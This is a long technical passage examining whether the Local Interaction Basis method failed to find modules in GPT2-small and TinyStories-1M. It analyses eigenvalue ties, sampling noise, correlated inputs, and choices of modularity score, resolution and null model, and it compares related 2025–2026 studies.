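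Accounts of the GPT2-small result differ slightly. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude in the paper that LIB gave sparser interactions than PCA "in some layers" of the language models. Apollo Research's summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes the improvement as slight for TinyStories-1M and absent for GPT2-small. The two accounts are compatible if the summary describes the whole model and the paper describes individual layers. Neither supports a claim that LIB made GPT2-small's interactions substantially sparser.

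### What the directions in GPT2-small represent

The first four LIB directions in GPT2-small track a token's position in the text, which accounts for around 97% of their variance. The first direction separates the first token from all the others, and the second grows steadily with position. The third and fourth rise and fall in waves. Together they trace a helix that other researchers had already found in the model. The pattern looks similar through most of the network, and PCA found nearly the same directions.

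The first two of these directions connect strongly to most of the output directions across the attention layer, which makes sense because attention often depends on token positions. The first also has the strongest influence on the variance node in layer normalisation, since GPT2 gives the first token an unusually large activation. Both directions therefore act as hubs, which can connect groups that would otherwise be separate.

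The researchers could not interpret most of the remaining directions. For each direction, they collected texts that gave it strongly positive, strongly negative or intermediate values, and looked for a common theme. Direction 105 at the start of block 6 responded most to the first token of surnames and brand names, such as "Ted Nugent" and "Tupperware", but other examples didn't fit. The strongest examples for direction 109 were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, with some surnames beginning with H. Neither theme explained the texts that produced intermediate values. The researchers worried that a few unusual documents dominated the extremes. They also examined three more directions chosen at random. Two had no clear meaning, and the third had a clear meaning only at its negative extreme.

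PCA directions were about equally hard to interpret, so the Jacobian step had not made interpretation easier. But this comparison was informal, because the researchers looked at examples and did not score how well an interpretation predicted a direction's values. They had done this scoring with frequencies in the addition networks.

They inspected the interactions in the same way, drawing block 6 of the graph with the first 50 directions in each layer. They chose the block arbitrarily and said the others looked similar. They could make little sense of the drawing apart from the effects of position, and described the edges across the attention and MLP layers as relatively dense.

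### The claim about modules

The paper reports that the researchers "do not find evidence of modularity" in LIB's graphs of the language models. This finding applies only to the graphs that LIB produced and leaves open whether the models themselves have modules. Apollo Research worded this slightly differently in its summary, saying that the method could identify no modules.

It is hard to tell how the researchers arrived at this. They say they will test both the sparsity and the modularity of the language models' graphs, but the section they cite contains only the edge-ablation test. They don't report Q for GPT2-small or TinyStories-1M, the resolution they used, or the groups the Leiden algorithm returned. They also did not compare the graphs with randomly rewired ones, or with graphs from an untrained network of the same design. Their remark that LIB would very likely not permit a "fine-grained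 modularity analysis on GPT2-small" suggests that they considered the graph too dense to be worth a detailed search.

A reader therefore cannot tell whether Q was close to zero or fairly high with groups that made no sense to a person. If Q had been, for example, 0.3 in GPT2-small and 0.1 in an untrained copy, training would have made the graph more modular, even if nobody could say what the groups did. If both had scored 0.1, the case against modules in this basis would be stronger than it is now. It should be possible to measure Q with the published code. According to its documentation, *rib (LIB)* can build the graph for any section of a supported language model, though its list of supported scripts covers only training, graph building and ablation, not finding modules.

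Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that LIB was promising on toy models but did not achieve its goal on language models. They had assumed that the basis is not overcomplete, but suspected that this was wrong for language models and wanted to extend the method to features in superposition. None of their experiments tested this explanation against the others.

### Related measurements since 2024

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of LIB on these or any other models. Researchers have since used Jacobians to choose directions in larger language models, and others have measured modularity in different kinds of graph, but no one seems to have combined the two as LIB did. The closest extension is *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which trains overcomplete dictionaries of features so that the Jacobian between them is sparse.

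*Shaped SAEs* (2026) takes the Jacobian from a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B to the final layer, averages it over many texts, and uses its singular vectors to find the directions that most affect the output. This resembles the global variant of LIB, but a plain average lets opposite effects on different texts cancel, so a direction can look unimportant when it isn't. LIB avoids this by squaring the derivatives before averaging.

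Singular vectors have been hard to interpret in other models too. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) translated the leading singular vectors of Jacobians in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into words. The vectors from early layers were unintelligible, and in Llama 3.2 3B they became interpretable only in later layers. Each Jacobian describes how the model processes one input, whereas LIB needs a single basis for a whole dataset, so the results are only loosely comparable.

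Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) made the most detailed measurements of Jacobians, in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. They computed exact Jacobians at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B on 1,000 text samples. They then multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to estimate how many independent directions of change persist through the network. Their measure was the effective rank, which equals r if r directions are equally strong and the others have no effect. In Llama, which has 4,096 directions, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole stack. In OLMo, the effective rank of the whole stack fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards. In models like these, a basis that ranks directions by their effect on the output would probably put a few very influential ones at the top.

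Fernando and Guitchounts also looked for groups, and they included the untrained control that is missing for LIB. They linked the coordinates of the residual stream within a layer according to how strongly their activations were correlated. The Leiden algorithm found between 6 and 87 communities per layer in all the models, including OLMo before training. In all 32 layers of the untrained OLMo, these communities accounted for more of the Jacobian's variance than random groups of the same sizes did, so part of the group structure must come from the architecture. Anyone who finds modules in a trained model's interaction graph would need a similar control before attributing them to training. Because the edges here are correlations in the standard coordinates, these results don't show whether LIB's graphs contain communities.

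*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a modularity score (Q) for GPT-2. The nodes are the model's 144 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and each edge is weighted by the number of channels through which two heads communicate. The largest connected part has 133 heads and splits into five communities with Q = 0.283. Five equal and fully separate groups would score 0.8. Across ten runs of the search with different random seeds, Q stayed between 0.264 and 0.285, and nine runs gave five communities. All five of the model's induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text, were in the same community in every run.

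GPT-2 can therefore show stable groups in a graph of whole components. This doesn't contradict the LIB result, because an attention head is a much larger unit than a direction, and two heads can be linked in this graph by one shared channel, however many directions they use for other purposes. The score is still a useful example of what a report on LIB's language-model graphs could have included, namely a value for Q, the sizes of the groups, and a check on how much the groups change between runs.

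New evidence also suggests that a change of basis can reveal separate functions. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained a rotation to place two chosen functions in separate subspaces, or sets of the new directions. They tested it first on recurrent networks, which process their input step by step, trained on 11 cognitive tasks. For two tasks with nothing in common, they removed each subspace in turn and checked whether performance fell on its own task but not on the other. In networks with the tanh activation function, the score on this test was 0.00 for groups of individual neurons, 0.37 for a rotation and 0.47 for a more general linear map. In networks with the softplus activation function, groups of neurons already scored 0.59.

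They then applied the same idea to syntax and meaning in pretrained language models and again found separable subspaces, although the same neurons contributed to both. Here they judged the separation by retrieval, checking whether a sentence's nearest neighbours were paraphrases in the meaning subspace and sentences with the same grammatical template in the syntax subspace.

This makes it more plausible that LIB missed a division, since a suitable rotation can separate functions that neurons mix together. But Saha and colleagues specified which two functions to separate and trained their method to do so, whereas LIB has to find any division from activations and derivatives alone. Two subspaces that carry different information may also interact heavily in the next layer. An interaction graph would measure that interaction, but the retrieval test does not.

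## Can the construction of the basis hide modules?

A modular network can look densely connected if a researcher describes it along the wrong axes, as in the rotated two-neuron network. So GPT2-small may have modules that LIB mixed together. One way to judge whether it did is to identify the modules LIB would be certain to find.

Suppose a network consists of two halves that exchange no information and receive statistically independent inputs. The activations of the halves are then uncorrelated, so the Gram matrix G has no nonzero entries linking them. No coordinate in the next layer depends on both halves, so M has no such entries either. Each eigenvector of either matrix therefore lies entirely in one half, and LIB returns two separate blocks, even if each neuron mixes the two halves. This argument fails if a direction in one half has the same eigenvalue as a direction in the other, or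 if the inputs to the two halves are correlated.

### Equal eigenvalues

If two eigenvalues of M are equal, M stretches every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors by the same amount, so it does not determine which pair of axes to use.

A small invented network illustrates the effect on a graph. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, normally distributed inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

y₁ = relu(x₁) and y₂ = relu(x₂),

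where relu replaces negative values with zero. This network has two completely separate parts. Along its true axes the graph has two edges, each with weight √½, or about 0.71, and nothing joins them.

LIB starts with the outputs, which are uncorrelated and each have a variance of about 0.34, so any pair of perpendicular axes can serve as their principal components. The inputs are already white. On each input the Jacobian is diagonal, with a 1 for each positive x and a 0 for each negative one. Each x is positive half the time, so M is ½ times the identity matrix, and any pair of perpendicular axes can serve as its eigenvectors.

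Axes turned by 45 degrees are therefore as valid as the true ones. Let u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and u₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and define v₁ and v₂ from y₁ and y₂ in the same way. The derivative of v₁ with respect to u₂ is ½ or −½ when exactly one of the inputs is positive, and 0 otherwise. The average of u₂², counting only the inputs where exactly one x is positive, is ½ + 1/π, or about 0.82. Multiplying by the squared derivative, ¼, and taking the square root gives an edge of 0.45. The other edges follow in the same way:

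| | from u₁ | from u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| to v₁ | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| to v₂ | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The squared weights add up to 1 along both sets of axes, so the rotation spreads the same total over four edges instead of two. Computed directly from these weights, without the logarithmic scale, Q falls from 0.5 to 0.14.

The ReLUs cause the problem. If the two units passed their inputs through unchanged, turning both layers by the same angle would still leave two separate edges. These axes are special only because the ReLUs act on x₁ and x₂ separately. The individual Jacobians contain this information, since they are nonzero only for x₁ on a quarter of the inputs and only for x₂ on another quarter. Averaging JᵀJ over all inputs discards this pattern and leaves a matrix that stays the same under any rotation. A method that also used higher-order statistics, such as how often two derivatives are nonzero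 together, could recover the axes.

The example is fragile, however. Doubling the strength of the first unit, so that y₁ = 2 relu(x₁), changes the diagonal of M to 2 and ½ and the output variances to 1.36 and 0.34. This removes all the ties, and LIB returns the true axes, with separate edges of weight 1.41 and 0.71.

In the theory paper, Bushnaq and colleagues expected such ties to be unusual in practice. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network unless the task has some symmetry, as the addition task does. The researchers expected up to two clean directions for each frequency, which differ only in phase. A tie between these two is harmless because they belong to the same module, but a tie between different frequencies would join two modules. Ties or near ties could partly explain why many LIB directions in these networks did not follow a single wave, but the researchers also noted that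 directions in the later layers need not have a single frequency.

### Nearly equal eigenvalues and a limited sample

Near ties are a more realistic worry than exact ones, because LIB estimates M from a sample of text and the estimate contains errors. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far such errors can turn the eigenvectors. According to *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020), the bound is proportional to the size of the error and inversely proportional to the gap between the eigenvalues. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) states that eigenvectors computed from a sample should be close to the true ones if the relevant eigenvalues are well separated.

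Suppose that the true M is a diagonal 2×2 matrix and that sampling adds an error of 0.05 to the off-diagonal entries. If the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, the axes turn by about 2 degrees. If they are 0.52 and 0.50, the same error turns the axes by 39 degrees, which is close to a complete mixture of the two directions.

The theorem also applies to whole subspaces. If ten directions have nearly equal eigenvalues, and all the other eigenvalues are far away, a sample can locate the ten-dimensional space they span but not the individual axes inside it. Noise therefore mainly mixes directions of similar importance. This does little to keep modules separate, because directions of similar importance need not belong to the same module. In the imagined GPT2-small with eight groups of 96 directions, if importance were unrelated to group membership, the next direction in the importance ranking would belong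 to a different group 88% of the time.

The Davis-Kahan bound describes the worst case. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, note that its constant cannot be improved in general, but derive a new bound that works well when the error is uncorrelated with the matrix. Random sampling errors may therefore do less damage than the classical bound allows. No bound helps with an exact tie, because there are no true axes for the estimate to approach.

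How serious this was for GPT2-small depends on the eigenvalues of M, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not publish. As a rough guess, suppose the largest is 1,000 times the smallest and the rest are spaced evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. Neighbouring eigenvalues would then differ by about 0.9% in GPT2-small, which has 768 directions, and by about 12% in TinyStories-1M, which has 64.

The relative sampling error is roughly 1/√N for N independent samples. Bushnaq and colleagues computed the Jacobians for GPT2-small on 500 sequences, or 512,000 tokens. The tokens in a sequence are not independent, so N lies between these two numbers, and the error is between 0.14% and 4.5%. With these guesses, sampling noise would turn neighbouring directions in GPT2-small by 9 to 42 degrees. For TinyStories-1M they used 50,000 sequences, or 10 million tokens, so its directions would turn by at most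 about 2 degrees.

Noise may thus have determined many of GPT2-small's axes, but probably few of TinyStories-1M's. The researchers found no evidence of modules in either model, so sampling noise is unlikely to fully explain the result.

It also bears on their decision not to use more text on GPT2-small. They assumed a gain of about the size seen in TinyStories-1M, but a wider model has more closely spaced eigenvalues and could benefit more from extra data. Compute time was a real obstacle, though, since 50,000 sequences would take about 100 days at the speed of the original run. Running TinyStories-1M again with only 500 sequences would take much less compute and would show how much of the advantage over PCA on that model came from the larger sample.

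### Modules with correlated inputs

More data would not help if the modules receive correlated inputs. LIB coordinates are always uncorrelated over the data, because whitening removes all correlations and the later steps don't reintroduce any. If two modules depend on correlated quantities, those quantities cannot both be LIB coordinates.

If x₁ and x₂ in the example of the two ReLU units have a correlation of 0.5 and everything else stays the same, whitening singles out their sum and difference. M has eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25 along these directions, so there is no tie, and LIB returns the sum and difference however large the sample is. Principal components likewise give the sum and difference of the outputs. The network still consists of two parts that never interact, but the edges are 0.85 and 0.28 into the sum of the outputs, and 0.15 and 0.42 into their difference.

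Making one unit stronger does not recover the true axes this time, because x₁ and x₂ remain correlated. This could easily matter for language models. If one module tracked whether a text is about law and another whether its style is formal, their inputs would be correlated in almost any collection of documents. The density of the graph depends on how strong the correlations are and how nonlinear the layer is, and nobody seems to have measured this for LIB.

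### One basis for all inputs

LIB fits a single basis to the Jacobians of all inputs together, and the resulting basis can be wrong for every input. Suppose that JᵀJ has eigenvalues 4 and 1 along two axes on half of the inputs, and the same eigenvalues along axes rotated by 45 degrees on the other half. The eigenvectors of the average lie at 22.5 degrees and match neither half. Each half would look modular in its own basis, but the pooled graph would show connections created by the averaging.

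Whether this is an error in the method is debatable. If the axes that separate a computation change from input to input, no fixed basis can show the modules. A better procedure would have to group the inputs first, for example by comparing their Jacobians, and then fit a separate basis to each group. The modules would then exist only relative to a type of input, which would make them less useful to anyone hoping to divide the model into parts once and study each separately.

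### Errors from the recursion and the GELU shortcut

LIB computes each basis from the one after it, so it is natural to worry that mistakes near the output spread backwards. The formulas limit this. Let K(x) be the Jacobian between the whitened coordinates of neighbouring layers, and let M′ be the next layer's version of M. Substituting the definition of the LIB coordinates gives

M = (1/n) Σₓ K(x)ᵀ M′ K(x).

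The calculation of M for each layer uses M′ from the next layer, but not the eigenvectors of M′. So if tied eigenvalues make one layer's axes arbitrary, the layer before it is unaffected. Errors in M′, however, carry over into M. GPT2-small has 12 blocks of six steps each, so errors could build up over 72 steps. Independent errors of 1% per step would add up to about 8%, but if every error increased M by 1%, M would roughly double.

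The global variant of the basis has no recursion, so comparing it with LIB helps test whether the recursion hides modules. On one of the addition networks, the two had almost identical edge counts and very similar directions, and their results on TinyStories-1M also agreed. The recursion is therefore unlikely to be hiding modules, although Bushnaq and colleagues did not report the comparison for GPT2-small, where errors pass through more layers.

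The agreement between the two variants is little evidence about whether other steps in the construction hide modules, because both variants whiten the activations, pool the inputs and take eigenvectors of an averaged matrix. In the two-unit example, the next layer is also the final layer, so the variants are identical and both fail.

The shortcut for GELU, the activation function in both language models, is less of a worry. It affects the edge weights but not the basis, since M contains ordinary derivatives in any case. For a single GELU unit with a standard normal input, the endpoint derivative gives an edge of 0.76, while the full integral gives 0.65. An error of this size could change the order in which edges are deleted, but it could not connect two separate modules, because a coordinate that has no effect on another has a derivative of zero everywhere, so both calculations give zero.

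### Evidence that other axes can separate functions

These failures matter only if better axes exist. The best evidence that they do comes from Saha and colleagues, who distinguished three levels of modularity. Two functions are modular at the unit level if they use different neurons. They are modular at the orthogonal level if a rotation puts them on different axes, even if they mix in the neurons. They are modular at the linear level if a more general linear map separates them, and its axes need not be perpendicular. Each level includes the one before. At every level, the coordinates fall into three blocks, one for each function and a residual block for everything else.

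For networks that perform explicit tasks, the test comes from neuroscience. A double dissociation occurs when damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. Saha and colleagues removed each block while the network was running, and computed

score = min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂),

with negative values counted as zero. Here s₁ and s₂ are the losses of accuracy on each task when its own block is missing, and c₁ and c₂ are the losses when the other task's block is missing.

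In one experiment, ten recurrent networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, with a signal indicating which to report. They were right about 87% of the time on both tasks. Without the motion block, accuracy fell to 50.8% on motion but only to 83.6% on colour. Without the colour block, it fell to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. Subtracting the larger side effect (0.036) from the smaller intended loss (0.314) gives a score of 0.28 for these averages. This result required a general linear map. Groups of neurons and rotations both scored close to zero at every block size tried.

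The tanh networks trained on 11 tasks behaved differently, since a rotation alone was enough to separate two unrelated tasks. The rotation scored 0.37, and no grouping of neurons came close. Saha and colleagues first sorted the neurons by how much each varied with each task, then ran a trained search for a better grouping, which reached only 0.08.

Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough map could produce a separation that is not really there. In the motion and colour networks, maps trained on the true answers scored 0.261, compared with 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts. Tasks that share computation also stayed together. When one task was the other with an added delay, the best linear score in either type of network was 0.05.

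The evidence from language models is weaker. The paper's abstract says that ablating the subspaces separates syntax from semantics, but the methods section describes a retrieval test for these models. The researchers list a test of behaviour, like the one on the recurrent networks, as a natural next step. For the retrieval test, they averaged the next-to-last layer's activations over all tokens of each sentence. They trained the map on 3,900 pairs of paraphrases, along with generated sentences that kept the grammar but changed the words. They then tested it on 627 other sentences, each with 70 generated paraphrases and 70 generated sentences with the same grammar.

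The syntax score is the relative advantage of the syntax block over the meaning block in finding sentences with the same grammar. The meaning score is defined the same way for paraphrases. A score of 0 means that neither block does better, and 1 means that only the intended block succeeds. These are the scores when only the nearest neighbour counts:

| Model and map | Syntax score | Meaning score |
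|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, groups of neurons | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Pythia 410M, rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 410M, general linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL, groups of neurons | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 XL, rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 XL, general linear map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The main text attributes the Pythia scores to GPT-2 XL, but the full results in the appendix give the correct model. GPT-2 XL is a larger version of GPT2-small, so its scores are the most relevant here. After a rotation, its syntax block still found paraphrases about half as often as its meaning block did. The researchers point out that paraphrases often share words, which makes the meaning result less surprising.

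### What a trained split implies for LIB

LIB's transformation is a general linear map, not just a rotation of the neurons, because whitening stretches the axes. But LIB requires the coordinates to be uncorrelated, a restriction that Saha and colleagues did not impose.

However, a split between two chosen functions is a much weaker finding than a division of the whole network. In the motion and colour networks, the linear map worked well when each block had only 15 of the 256 dimensions. Removing the residual block reduced accuracy to about 72% on both tasks, so the network also relied on something that the two tasks shared or that neither block contained. In a language model, syntax and meaning could likewise have separate subspaces while most other directions interact densely.

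Supervision also makes the search easier. LIB orders directions only by how strongly they affect the next layer, so it can fail to separate two functions with the same influence. The trained split is therefore evidence that LIB could have missed something, but it doesn't show that a better unsupervised method would find many modules in GPT2-small.

### Tests of the basis

The most direct test would be to build a network with known modules and check whether LIB recovers them. The five addition networks would suit this test because they have no layer normalisation to link the parts. A researcher could run two of them side by side as a single network, with 256 entries in its residual stream, and give each its own pair of numbers to add. LIB should then return two blocks with no edges between them. Applying a random rotation to the combined stream, and adjusting the weights to compensate, shouldn't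 change the result, because the basis doesn't depend on the starting coordinates.

Variations on this network would separate the possible causes of failure. Two copies of the same network would tie every eigenvalue with another. Feeding the same numbers to two different networks would correlate their activations without letting them interact. Reducing the data would show how many samples LIB needs before the blocks appear. If LIB failed on these networks, its graphs of GPT2-small would be weak evidence about whether that model has modules. If it succeeded on all of them, a badly constructed basis would be a much less likely explanation for low modularity.

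A researcher could test GPT2-small itself, without planting modules, by computing the basis from two separate sets of 500 sequences and comparing the directions. Directions that don't reappear in the second set probably reflect noise, and their edges shouldn't count as evidence about the model. The method already computes the eigenvalues of M, which would show in advance which directions are unlikely to reappear.

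The researcher could then search within each group of nearly tied directions for the rotation that leaves the fewest necessary edges. The new axes would satisfy LIB's criterion almost as well as the old ones, so this would be a fair way to choose between them. At present each attention or MLP layer of GPT2-small needs at least about 29,000 edges to stay within the loss limit. A drop to a few thousand, confirmed on held-out text, would show that much of the density came from the choice of axes. A random rotation of the whitened activations would also be a useful comparison. If it needed no more edges than LIB or PCA, neither method would have revealed any sparse structure.

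## Can the choice of graph measure hide modules?

Even if LIB found the right axes for GPT2-small, the researchers would still have to divide a graph with hundreds of thousands of edges per layer into groups. They would have to choose a quantity to maximise, how to weight the edges, how fine the groups should be, and how to combine thousands of inputs into one graph. Poor choices could hide real modules or produce meaningless groups.

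A poor score can't explain the whole result, though. The edge-ablation test doesn't use Q, and GPT2-small still needed 5% to 20% of the edges across its attention and MLP layers. The score matters for the further claim that these edges don't fall into groups.

### One strong node or many weak edges

Bushnaq and colleagues used Q as an easily computed substitute for node-connectivity, the smallest number of nodes whose deletion disconnects two modules. Q measures edge weight instead, and the two measures can rank graphs in opposite orders.

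The two four-node blocks from earlier, with edges of strength 1 inside each block, can be joined in two ways. In the first version, every possible edge between the blocks has strength 0.1. In the second, there are no edges between the blocks, but a ninth node in the first layer sends an edge of strength 3 to each of the four nodes in the second layer. Deleting the ninth node separates the blocks in the second version, whereas the first version stays connected until at least four nodes are deleted. The second version is therefore more modular by node-connectivity but less modular by Q, which is 0.41 for the first version and 0.16 for the second.

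GPT2-small has nodes like the ninth one, namely the directions that track token position and the variance nodes in layer normalisation.

### Where the logarithm comes from

To bring Q closer to node-connectivity, the researchers replaced each edge weight E with

log(E/ε),

where ε is the smallest edge that the ablation test had to keep. The idea comes from their theory paper, which argues that networks with weakly interacting modules have more degeneracy. Suppose that module A affects module B through a few of A's nodes. Changes to A's parameters that leave A's own output alone may still disturb B, unless they also preserve the values of these connecting nodes. Each connecting node therefore removes some of A's freedom.

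A weak connection removes less, because B hardly notices a small change in a node that barely affects it. If w is the strength of the connection and c is the largest rise in loss that one is willing to ignore, Bushnaq and colleagues estimate the lost freedom as

1 − 2 log w / log c,

as a fraction of what a connection of strength 1 would remove. With c = 10⁻⁶, a connection of strength 0.1 removes two thirds, one of strength 0.01 removes a third, and one of strength 0.001 removes nothing. One connection of strength 0.1 thus counts as much as two of strength 0.01. The point where the cost reaches zero is the square root of c, and ε plays that part in LIB.

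The estimate assumes that the connecting nodes constrain the module independently and that each would remove about the same amount of freedom at full strength. The researchers call it a rough approximation and a starting guess.

The theory paper proposes finding the division with the smallest sum of logarithms between modules. That sum is zero when all the nodes are in one group, so a search also needs some reward for dividing the graph. Q provides one by comparing each group with chance. Apollo Research described the score in the experiments as the theory paper's metric, although the two differ.

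The other change affects hubs. The theory counts each connecting node once, and a footnote suggests summing all the weights from that node before taking the logarithm. LIB takes the logarithm of each edge separately. If a node has ten edges of strength 0.1 into another module and the cut-off is 0.001, then with base-10 logarithms it contributes log(1/0.001) = 3 under the theory. Under LIB it contributes 10 × log(0.1/0.001) = 20, the same as ten nodes with one edge each. LIB would count a position direction that connects to most of 768 outputs hundreds of times.

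A simple way to check whether this matters is to delete the position directions and the variance nodes from the graph and run the search again. If GPT2-small split into groups with a few nodes per layer removed, it would be modular in the sense Bushnaq and colleagues originally wanted.

### What the cut-off does to the score

On the two example graphs, the logarithm does what it is meant to do, provided that ε is small enough:

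| Edge weights | Blocks joined by weak edges | Blocks joined by one strong node |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Logarithmic, ε = 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Logarithmic, ε = 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Logarithmic, ε = 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

When ε is 0.01 or less, the graph with the single strong node has the higher score. But the other graph's score depends heavily on ε. At ε = 0.01, the strong edges have weight log 100 = 2 and the weak ones log 10 = 1, so a tenfold difference becomes twofold. As ε falls further, the ratio of the weights approaches 1 and Q approaches zero, although the network hasn't changed.

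The effect grows with the number of modules. If the imagined GPT2-small has eight groups of 96 directions, with edges of strength 1 within groups and 0.1 between them, Q is 0.46 on the original weights but 0.10 on the logarithmic weights with ε = 0.01.

The value of ε depends on the ablation test. With a stricter limit on lost performance, the test keeps smaller edges, which lowers ε and usually lowers Q as well. Since the limit for the language models was arbitrary, any Q for GPT2-small would need to be reported with its ε, and preferably with results for several values of ε.

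The formula also gives odd weights near the cut-off. The edge with weight ε gets a logarithmic weight of zero, even though ε is defined as the weight of an edge that the test had to keep. Weaker edges get negative weights, which Q is not designed for. The theory implies that these edges should count as zero.

The code stores the squares of the edge weights, which could distort Q if ε is not squared too. Squaring both leaves Q unchanged, because log(E²/ε²) is twice log(E/ε) and the common factor cancels. If only the edges were squared, the graph with weak edges would score 0.50 at ε = 0.01 instead of 0.17.

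### How fine the groups should be

The Leiden algorithm can optimize different quality functions, and modularity is only one of those offered by leidenalg, a Python package that implements it. According to its documentation, leidenalg can handle graphs with millions of nodes. GPT2-small's graph would have about 56,000 nodes if every layer kept 768 directions, so size alone should not have prevented a search.

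Most software adds a resolution setting γ to the score, which multiplies the part that accounts for chance:

Q = Σ [ L/m − γ(K/2m)² ].

According to the manual of igraph, a widely used network library, γ = 1 gives the original definition of modularity. In the graph with weak edges between the blocks, the two blocks are the best division for any γ between 0.18 and 1.82 on the original weights. Below that range a single group scores higher, and above it the blocks break into smaller pieces. With logarithmic weights, the range shrinks to between 0.67 and 1.33 for ε = 0.01, and to between 0.80 and 1.20 for ε = 0.001.

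Bushnaq and colleagues lowered γ to 0.5 for the addition network with the clearest modules. If they had used the same setting on the imagined GPT2-small with eight groups and ε = 0.01, a single group would have scored 0.50 and the eight true groups 0.16, so the search would have returned one module instead of eight.

Even at γ = 1, small modules can disappear in a large graph. Suppose that two groups have total attached weights K₁ and K₂, and that edges of total weight e join them. Merging the two groups raises Q whenever

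e > γK₁K₂/2m.

The right-hand side shrinks as the total weight m of the graph grows, so in a large enough graph a single edge between two modules will merge them. Network scientists call this the resolution limit. Suppose GPT2-small had only 29,000 edges between two layers, all of weight 1, and one of them joined two fully connected blocks with ten directions in each layer. Each block would have 100 internal edges, so K would be 201 and the right-hand side would be 0.70. That is less than the weight of the connecting edge, so the blocks would merge. At γ = 0.5 the same happens to blocks with up to 13 directions in each layer. A researcher looking for circuits might well be interested in groups of this size.

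Raising γ brings small groups back but breaks up large ones, so no single setting suits a network with modules of very different sizes. *Identification of Natural Modularity*, a forum post about modularity in neural networks, criticizes popular definitions for needing a notion of scale and seeks a definition without one. A more practical approach is to try many settings, as in ideanet, an R package for network analysis that runs the Leiden algorithm at various values of γ and keeps the divisions that are best for some part of the range. A division that stays best over a wide range is more convincing than one that appears at a single hand-picked value. On an addition network, this procedure could show whether the grouping by frequency is stable or depends on γ being close to 0.5.

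### What counts as chance in a layered graph

The ordinary modularity score, Q, compares a graph with a random one in which any node can connect to any other. An interaction graph has edges only between neighbouring layers. The random graph therefore includes edges that cannot exist, such as those between layer 1 and layer 7, and has too few between neighbouring layers.

This can make a network look modular when it isn't. A network of eight layers in which every node affects every node in the next layer equally strongly has no modules. But if we put the first three layers in one group, the middle two in another and the last three in a third, five of the seven sets of edges lie inside groups and Q is 0.38. With 72 equal sets of edges, the number in GPT2-small, dividing the layers into eight or nine such groups would give a Q of about 0.78. A high Q for a deep network could therefore reflect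 only its layers.

A better score for one pair of layers replaces the squared term with a product. Let S be the weight of all the edges that leave a group's nodes in the first layer, and T the weight of all the edges that arrive at its nodes in the second. Then

Q = Σ [ L/m − γ(S/m)(T/m) ].

At γ = 1, a uniform graph scores exactly zero under this formula however we divide it. Averaging the score over all pairs of neighbouring layers would remove the reward for bands. Directed modularity, which igraph also offers, matches this formula when the network has two layers. With more layers, its null model again includes edges between distant layers, and the uniform eight-layer network scores 0.39.

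The formula that Bushnaq and colleagues print is closer to the two-sided score than to the ordinary one, since it multiplies the weights of nodes in neighbouring layers. But it divides by 2m while counting each edge once, whereas the ordinary formula counts each edge twice. For a single pair of layers, it is therefore exactly half of the two-sided score at γ = 0.5. A uniform graph then scores 0.25 when all its nodes are in one group, and less when they are divided. The extra factor of 2 may be only a slip in the notation, because packages such as leidenalg calculate the score themselves. It is unclear from the documentation of *rib (LIB)* which version the researchers ran.

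Random graphs can score highly even with the right formula. In the earlier example, where each of eight nodes had one partner in the next layer, Q stays at 0.875 when the partners are shuffled at random, so the score is high only because the graph has so few edges. If each of 768 directions had two random partners in the next layer, the graph would consist of long loops, and cutting these into about 39 pieces would give a Q of around 0.95. The layer normalisation steps in GPT2-small are mostly one-to-one and would raise Q in the same way.

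These chains also show that a stable score doesn't imply stable groups. Moving every cut a few nodes along the chain changes the groups but not Q, so two runs of the Leiden algorithm could give almost the same Q and still group the nodes differently.

Chance produces lower modularity scores in denser graphs. For a random graph with r equal edges at each node, spectral graph theory gives an upper limit on modularity of roughly 2/√r. In GPT2-small, each direction kept between 38 and 154 incoming edges, giving limits of about 0.32 and 0.16. A Q of 0.1 in these graphs could come from chance alone, and even 0.3 would need a comparison with random graphs.

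A natural test is to shuffle the edge weights within each pair of layers and compare the modularity of the shuffled graphs with that of the real graph, as the early studies of neurons did with connection weights. The shuffled graphs have the same layers and the same number of strong edges, so they would score as highly as the real graph if bands or sparsity explained its score. Shuffling that also keeps each node's total weight would control for hubs. The published results for the language models don't include such a comparison.

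Statistical block models have the comparison with random graphs built in. A block model gives every pair of groups its own typical edge strength and is scored on how well the groups predict the whole graph, with a penalty for each additional group. In a random graph, extra groups don't improve the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty, so the best fit is a single group. A block model can also describe a group in one layer that feeds two different groups in the next. Q would count at least one of those connections as an edge between modules, even if the pattern is regular.

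Trained networks also show little separation under other measures. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) defined its own measure of clusterability and searched for groups with spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph. The clusters in pre-trained models were highly enmeshed. This makes it less likely that low modularity is a quirk of Q, although the paper did not use LIB's graphs. Adding a term to the training loss that rewards separate clusters produced models with smaller circuits, but their clusters did not specialise more in particular tasks.

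### One graph for all inputs

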